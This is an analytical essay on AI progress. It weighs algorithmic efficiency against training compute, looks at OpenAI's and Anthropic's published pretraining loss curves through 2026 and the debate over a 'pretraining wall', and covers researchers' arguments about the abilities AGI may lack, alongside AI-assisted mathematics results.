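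Scale also matters less if companies compare each model with a recent one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. The company can remove the effect of scale by using the 2026 methods in a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

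The two answers are close because compute grew only threefold between the models. They would be further apart in a comparison with an LSTM from 2012, which would include more than a decade of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation, with short gaps between models, and so overestimate their progress only slightly. The guess is reasonable, but only the companies can check it, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

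### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, many Claude models of 2026 used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

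Epoch AI estimates that xAI used five times that limit for Grok 4 in mid-2025. If some Claude models advanced the frontier a year later with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, better methods must have more than made up for the smaller amount of compute.

The disclosure is less informative about Anthropic's largest models. In a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong thread about the figures, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the same thread, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so heavy use of reinforcement learning can't account for the missing compute.

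According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, at 2.65 compared with 2.09. With their average k of 0.168, closing that gap without better methods would take 28 times as much training compute. Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from thinking for longer before it answers, which uses compute that is not counted as training compute.

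### Forecasting from training compute alone

A forecaster who tracks only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5 and underestimated the Claude models of 2026. The error grows with time because the growth rates of compute and efficiency multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow 30-fold.

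Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs 2,000 times today's training compute with today's methods. The table shows how long effective compute would take to reach that level, using Epoch AI's best estimate of the efficiency gain and both ends of its interval. In the last column, spending stays flat and compute grows only because chips improve.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 1.49× a year |
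|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 years | 19 years |
| 2× | 3.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 50× | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

In this example, a slowdown in compute delays AGI by less than a year if methods improve tenfold a year, and by more than 14 years if they don't improve at all. The table assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate in both columns, which is probably too optimistic for the last one. Efficiency gains that depend on scale would shrink if training runs grew more slowly, and developers also need compute to find better methods.

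Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single training runs no longer have to be so large. Companies use compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for 60% to 80% of AI progress and lists compute for experiments as one of the things that progress depends on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their compute, which would reveal more than the size of their largest run.

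Experiments take so much compute because small ones can be misleading. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying the same about many ideas at OpenAI. A company that tests 50 ideas, each with 2% of the compute of its largest model, uses as much compute on the tests as on the model. Smaller tests would use less compute but could miss the best ideas. The invented method in the earlier table made no difference at 10²³ FLOP, so a company that ran only tests of that size would have had no reason to keep it.

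## Have the returns to pretraining faded?

In late 2024 many people in the AI industry came to believe that larger pretraining runs were no longer producing much better models. If they were right, growth in compute would do little to bring AGI closer, and developers would have to rely on post-training or something new.

The belief that the returns to pretraining have faded spread through press reports. In November 2024 The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

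OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API that July.

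People who said that pretraining had hit a wall could mean any of three things:

- Loss had stopped falling as the scaling laws predict.
- Loss was still falling, but a lower loss no longer brought much more ability.
- Loss and ability were both still improving, but the next step cost more than it was worth.

The difference matters to forecasters because more compute would be wasted on pretraining if the scaling laws had failed, whereas cheaper chips and better methods would eventually solve a problem of cost. Outsiders couldn't test any of these claims properly at the time, because no leading company published its pretraining losses. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

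### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table follows 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report on the proposal.

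| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
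| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 |

In terms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra as someone choosing among 2.1.

The loss fell by 0.073 in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by only 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and by 0.127 in the 11 months after that. So the people who complained of a plateau had noticed a real slowdown in OpenAI's models during those 33 months. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5.

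GPT-4.5 is the best test of why the loss stalled, because it was the only model of those years for which OpenAI greatly increased pretraining compute. Its loss was 0.037 lower than GPT-4's, so extra compute still helped. It is harder to say whether it helped as much as a scaling law would predict, but the new figures allow a rough check. Since a model has now reached 0.732, the irreducible loss on this code can't be higher than that, so at least 0.181 of GPT-4's loss was reducible. On web text, the Chinchilla formula implies that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have reached 0.859 or lower, but it reached 0.876.

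The apparent shortfall depends on the 30% figure, which was calculated with an exponent of 0.154. If the exponent on OpenAI's code is 0.10 and the irreducible loss is 0.732, the same calculation gives exactly 0.876. Exponents vary a lot between kinds of data, so the published losses can't show whether the scaling law failed.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, which is evidence against the claim that lower loss had stopped bringing ability. The claim about cost fits the evidence best, because after GPT-4.5 OpenAI went back to base models with higher losses, such as 0.902 for GPT-4.1 and 0.893 for GPT-5. OpenAI knew how to train a better base model but chose not to build its main products on one, presumably because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave more ability for the money.

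OpenAI took a year to release a model with a lower loss than GPT-4.5, and that model's loss was only 0.005 lower. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the first to clearly beat GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan responded to Pachocki's post by publishing Anthropic's own curve. These are the values that 机器之心 reported from it.

| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
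| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Autumn 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| August 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.231 |
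| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because the two companies used different text. The unit also matters, since a loss per character is about a quarter of the same loss per token. The rates of decline aren't comparable either, because a fall of 0.01 may be much harder to achieve on one scale than on the other.

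Each curve can still be compared with its own past. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to 机器之心, it then fell by just over 0.012 in the year from mid-2024. From that point to the release of Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.02 a year. Anthropic's progress therefore also slowed during the period of the press reports, but it didn't stop, and it later returned to something like its earlier pace.

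Internal models make the end of the curve look steeper if a chart plots them by when they existed but plots public models by release date. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, before it had released any model that good. Measured this way, the loss fell by 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the best internal model, but the true rate was probably somewhat lower.

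### How sharp was the break?

Two days after OpenAI's figures came out, METR published an analysis of them by Cotra and Denain. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, joined at the date that gave the best fit, February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model, which would have made the recent decline look even steeper.

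The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only five points determine the steep line, and the gentle line averages a fast year with nearly three slow ones. METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The recent decline is only about twice as fast as the decline in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

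In an update, METR said Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggested that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Why ability did not speed up with it

If loss were a good measure of ability, OpenAI's models should have started improving much faster in February 2026. METR found no change in the trend around that time in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

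AI ability sped up during a period when the loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's faster trend began in early 2024, "ironically when people were saying pretraining was hitting a wall".

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and argues that the speed-up of 2024 happened mainly at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the industry's best scores did not accelerate twice. nostalgebraist admits that the data for a single company are sparse. But if the account is right, neither company's rate of improvement in ability changed when OpenAI's rate of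 improvement in loss did.

On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation. They suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts and in how well the finished model uses extra output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. Benchmarks usually don't limit how much a model writes, so progress in either raises the score. If OpenAI improved mostly at using output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mostly at prediction in 2026, its scores could have risen steadily throughout.

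There is some reason to treat these as separate abilities. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI said chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking, does not lower the model's perplexity. The explanation also fits how a company works, since OpenAI could have moved researchers and chips from one kind of training to the other.

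However, the score rose by less than the fall in loss would suggest. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that ratio, the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have added 50 points by itself. The score rose by 27, while OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning. METR's explanation would then require OpenAI's models to have become worse at using output tokens, which is hard to believe. More likely, a given reduction in loss now adds fewer points than it did for GPT-4.5. This could be because ability really is becoming less sensitive to loss, because part of the recent fall is specific to OpenAI's code, or because points on the index are harder to gain at higher scores. The ratio is also weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models.

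Researchers can test METR's idea by making models answer without writing out any reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems this way. If the idea is right, scores on such tests should have started rising much faster in early 2026, even though ordinary scores did not. METR describes the 5 December note as an unfinished update that it reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

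### What made the loss fall faster in 2026?

In a footnote to the post, OpenAI's Pachocki attributed most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and only part to automation. OpenAI's staff gave a similar account in a separate report on 18 November. Those who pretrained GPT-6 Astra said humans had come up with every idea they considered important. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some credited Codex with an important insight.

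Whether Codex caused the steep decline matters for forecasts that rely on AI speeding up AI research. If it had, better models might make the next decline steeper. But OpenAI says the steep decline started before AI contributed much to the ideas behind it.

Replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) goes further and argues that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements and used computing capacity it could not exploit before. The timing is plausible, since outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. gw calls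 this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Remarks by OpenAI's leaders earlier in the year support this reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that, when GPT-5.5 came out in April, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Brockman said the model completed two years of research but was also a beginning. The loss fell by another 0.087 over the next seven months. Pachocki could probably predict this improvement because much of the research was already finished.

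More compute alone can't explain the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and lowered the loss by 0.037. GPT-6.2 Astra lowered it by another 0.115. If each tenfold increase in compute still lowered the loss by only 0.037, OpenAI would have needed more than a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute within 21 months, while its total capacity was only about tripling each year. Either OpenAI's methods and data improved a great deal, or GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient run that made the returns to compute look worse than they were. Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which points towards better methods.

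The forecast depends on whether OpenAI is now finding improvements faster or released several years' worth of them within one year. Faster discovery would keep the curve steep. If OpenAI released a backlog, a better guide is the average rate since GPT-4, which is 0.041 a year, about a quarter of the recent rate. The smaller change at Anthropic is some evidence for a backlog, because advances that spread through the industry should have produced a similar break in both curves.

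### Could the curve be misleading?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Since every model predicts the same sample, its size shouldn't add much random error to the differences between models. The greater danger is that a small sample of one company's code doesn't represent text in general. Newer models may also have an advantage because they were trained on recent public code, including code that uses programming tools that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

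Another concern, which thezvi passes on, is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would have a loss about 3% higher, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. Correcting GPT-4o's loss for this would lower it by 0.027, more than the entire fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

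An uncorrected change of tokenizer could have hidden real progress in 2024, making the plateau look flatter and the later speed-up look larger. But tokenizer changes can't have caused the steady fall in loss across five releases in 2026 unless OpenAI kept changing tokenizers and each change happened to lower the loss.

Ord also objects that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones did. Replacing novels with programs in the training data will lower the loss on programs, but may make the model worse at predicting novels. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

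In the open-weight models that Ivanov tested, losses on different kinds of text rose and fell together, so the whole decline is unlikely to be specific to code. But a strong correlation across very different models is still compatible with a shift of a few hundredths within one company's series, which would be a large part of what OpenAI's curve measures. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

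### Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The post doesn't specify these abilities, and Pachocki thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki wants the leading companies to agree on how to evaluate models in this range, and on what to disclose, before developers first use them.

The forecast relies mainly on results in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems, and groundbreaking results began to appear when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In September it announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, using around 10,000 AI agents. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

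How soon the loss reaches this range depends on which rate continues. The table extrapolates in a straight line from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026.

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's rate since February 2026) | 2–3 months | 4 months |
| 0.041 (average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 9 months | 15 months |
| 0.022 (METR's rate before February 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

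These are times until OpenAI has such a base model, and a public release would come later. The shortest time is plausible. 日本時事新聞 points out that the remaining gap to 0.70 is smaller than the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September.

The prediction about abilities deserves much less trust. A single threshold, which OpenAI identified only after the model had crossed it, is weak evidence of where the next one will be. The mathematical results also needed reinforcement learning and thousands of agents working together, so the loss of 0.76 may have been only one of several conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked when the chart came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but general strength is much easier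 to forecast than particular abilities.

### What would measure the returns to compute?

The returns to compute are the improvement a developer gets from more compute when everything else stays the same. Neither company's curve measures this, because both plot loss against date, and many things besides compute change over time.

Suppose a company trains models with the same compute and methods for two years, so its loss stays at 0.90, of which 0.40 is reducible. In the third year it uses 100 times as much compute, and the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 0.70. Plotted over time, its loss is flat and then drops steeply, although the returns to compute never changed. Conversely, if extra compute had stopped helping but researchers kept finding better methods, the loss would fall smoothly and the company might wrongly attribute the improvement to compute.

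Plotting progress by calendar date can also mislead in smaller ways. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If gw is right that GPT-6.2 Astra shares its base model with the system that solved Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had that base model at least two months before Astra's date on the chart. Companies also slow down for reasons unrelated to returns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Anthropic's curve may flatten in 2027 as a result, and an observer unaware of the delay could easily mistake that for another wall.

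Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP. Such a chart would show whether the plateau was a period in which compute did not grow, but the models on it would still differ in methods and data. To isolate the effect of compute, a company would have to publish the losses of a series of runs that differ only in size, along with the loss it predicted for the largest run before training began. Reporting loss per character and on several kinds of text would also keep changes in tokenizer or in the share of code from distorting the result.

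OpenAI probably has most of this already, because developers fit scaling laws to small runs before they pay for large ones. A new experiment, training a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's methods and data but only as much compute as GPT-4 used, would also be fairly cheap. A loss close to 0.76 would mean better methods and data produced nearly all of the improvement since 2023, and a loss close to 0.91 would mean compute did.

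## Does general intelligence need something this approach lacks?

Loss could keep falling for years without leading to AGI if general intelligence depends on an ability that this kind of training teaches poorly or not at all. Several prominent AI researchers believe it does. They disagree about which ability is missing, but each argues that people have the ability, that AGI would need it, and that no affordable amount of compute will teach it to a language model. Supporters of scaling can answer that AGI doesn't need the ability, that more compute will produce it, or that developers can add it to existing models.

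### Learning from fewer examples

Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million words, or 200 million tokens. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many.

Making the model larger doesn't close this gap. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.6, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. The 3.6 is a rough estimate because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much larger datasets, but Kim and colleagues got similar losses when they trained models on 200 million tokens. Their best methods had the same effect as about five times as much text, which would still leave a 15,000-fold gap.

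In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, where this difference comes from. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

One common answer is that evolution did the pretraining for us. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they have recognised cars since early childhood. Evolution is a much weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped our evolution. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning. This is plausible, although evolution could also have given us general abilities, such as reasoning about causes, that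 happen to help with programming.

A better answer from supporters of scaling is that developers can tolerate the inefficiency, because they train a model once and can then run as many copies as they like. That makes it practical to train on 75,000 times as much text as a person reads, provided the text exists. For some work it doesn't, because nobody has written down how a particular firm operates or what people have learned in a year-old field.

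### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use in the first week but valuable after six months of learning on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns during a job must fit in its context, the text it can consider at once. A context of a million tokens would hold about seven weeks of work at 20,000 words a day.

Sutskever thinks people overlook this problem because they usually imagine AGI as a system that already knows how to do every job. Humans aren't like that, since they lack most knowledge and learn it as they need it. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

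Developers have two obvious workarounds. They can have the model write notes and read them later, or they can train it on records of the work. The second option risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that no amount of text in the context can replace real continual learning, and quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that developers cannot turn today's post-training into continual learning.

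Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", agrees that current models lack continual learning but calls forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning. That system is still only a goal, but if they are right about forgetting, fixing it would take an improvement to neural networks that developers might be able to add to language models.

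### Learning from experience

Sutton has a more basic objection to language models, which he considers a dead end, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025). A model trained to predict text learns what a person would probably write next, but the text doesn't respond to the model, so it doesn't learn from the results of acting on what it has learned. In a talk covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys, and said that AI needs a source of data that is experiential, not static. The supply of human writing is also limited, while an agent that acts in the world produces more data the longer it runs. If the methods that can use more computation win, as "The Bitter Lesson" argues, learning from experience should eventually beat imitation.

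Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Patel describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, and argues that a model trained first on human text can learn much faster from the results of its own attempts. Patel also compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out too but did not lead civilisation down a dead end.

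The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning is loose, because a wrong guess about a token doesn't change the rest of the text, whereas an agent's mistake changes what happens to it next. But Patel is right about the practical point, since developers have already added some experience to imitation. Reasoning models have learned from their own successes and failures since o1. They still lack experience of the open world, because they practise on tasks that companies build and stop learning before release. Sutton thinks this can't be enough, because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world.

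Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas, according to a transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast. In that case, Sutton would be right about the best design, but this would not change when AGI arrives.

### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that developers would not reach human-level AI by "just scaling up" large language models, as Fortune (2025) reported. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about how objects behave, and that training models to predict video the way language models predict text won't fix this. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of what changes between frames, such as the exact movement of leaves, is also unpredictable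 and unimportant. LeCun wants models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen, without such details.

The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* concludes that if models can't learn from video as they learn from text, and the reason is not a shortage of compute or data, then more of either won't help. OpenAI's experiments with predicting pixels are some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the models learned useful things about images. But they needed far more compute than rival methods.

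How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so a system could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher. The definition of high-level machine intelligence used in the survey of researchers requires a system to do every task, so LeCun's objection could be decisive there. It's also unclear how well a model can do desk jobs that involve physical objects, such as designing machinery, by relying on written descriptions.

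### Generalising reliably

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that scores well on hard tests can still replace one bug with another when a user points it out, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

Sutskever suspects that companies cause part of this by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. Suppose one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another does almost as well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Today's models are like the first student, but trained even more heavily on a narrow set of tasks.

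A better training signal might speed up learning without solving this. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it finishes a task and receives a score. A value function estimates partway through how well the task is going, so the model can learn sooner. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks training could achieve the same results without them, only more slowly.

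Companies can compensate for poor generalisation by training models on more kinds of tasks. If they can build training tasks for nearly everything people are paid to do, poor generalisation will make AGI more expensive but won't prevent it. This approach works best where software can check the answer, and it fails for problems that nobody thought to include.

Sutskever's own prediction is hard to test. In the interview, he said that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. He has ideas about the solution but won't discuss them publicly. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, so he has a financial interest in the objection, just as the companies that are scaling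 up have a financial interest in rejecting it.

### How many researchers share these doubts?

The most quoted evidence of expert opinion is a survey for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder, and 19% worked in companies, according to van der Weij. The report, by a panel of 24 researchers, lists weaknesses much like those above, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and reasoning about causes.

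In the question, "current AI approaches" includes everything in use, not just language models, so the respondents were doubting a wider range of methods than LeCun was. But "scaling up" suggests adding no new ideas. Someone who thought AGI needed one modest discovery, and expected it within three years, could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The result is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that researchers gave scaling a 24% chance.

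The survey also predates most of the progress in reasoning models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, the median expert in spring 2026 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, but that forecast covers AGI by any method. The two results are compatible if most experts expect AGI to come from scaling plus something else. More information may not settle the matter soon, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

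Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics, have changed their emphasis as the evidence changed. Their 2024 essay "AI scaling myths" said there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. It argued that scaling laws predict loss rather than the abilities people care about, that developers were running out of good text, and that the market was pushing developers towards smaller models. The point about loss has held up well, and OpenAI did return to smaller models for much of 2025. But training sets kept growing, and in 2026 loss fell quickly again.

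Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they describe a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. To measure it, they give AI agents long, messy assignments, such as doing a research project and writing it up. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Those results came out in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

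### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI results in mathematics are the hardest test so far of the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous geometry problem. In September OpenAI's agents built on earlier human research to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*). OpenAI released hundreds more results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

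Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and running a second, independently written checker, both without errors, and finding that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Few people had expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. This happened less than a year later, with Navier–Stokes. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) then gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, according to *An Anthropic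 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Some forecasters who gave low odds had argued that pattern matching can't produce deep creativity, that AI would need entirely new architectures, or that training a model to surpass experts might be a different problem from training it to equal them. AI has now passed all three supposed limits in mathematics. Tao had said that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and Alpöge describes Claude supplying much of that, although Alpöge chose the direction. Humans may have been getting close too. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

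The proof is much weaker evidence against the other objections. Claude had read far more mathematics than any person could, so its success doesn't show that it can learn from few examples, only that a model can do without this ability in a field with an enormous literature and software that checks its work. The model's parameters presumably didn't change during the project, so notes, context and a human partner were enough to sustain about six weeks of work. The project also didn't test knowledge of the physical world.

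The results also don't show whether models generalise reliably. As Williams points out, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs are ideal for current methods because a checker can reject every wrong attempt and only one has to succeed. Someone planning a wedding gets one attempt, and no program can check in advance whether the guests will enjoy it.

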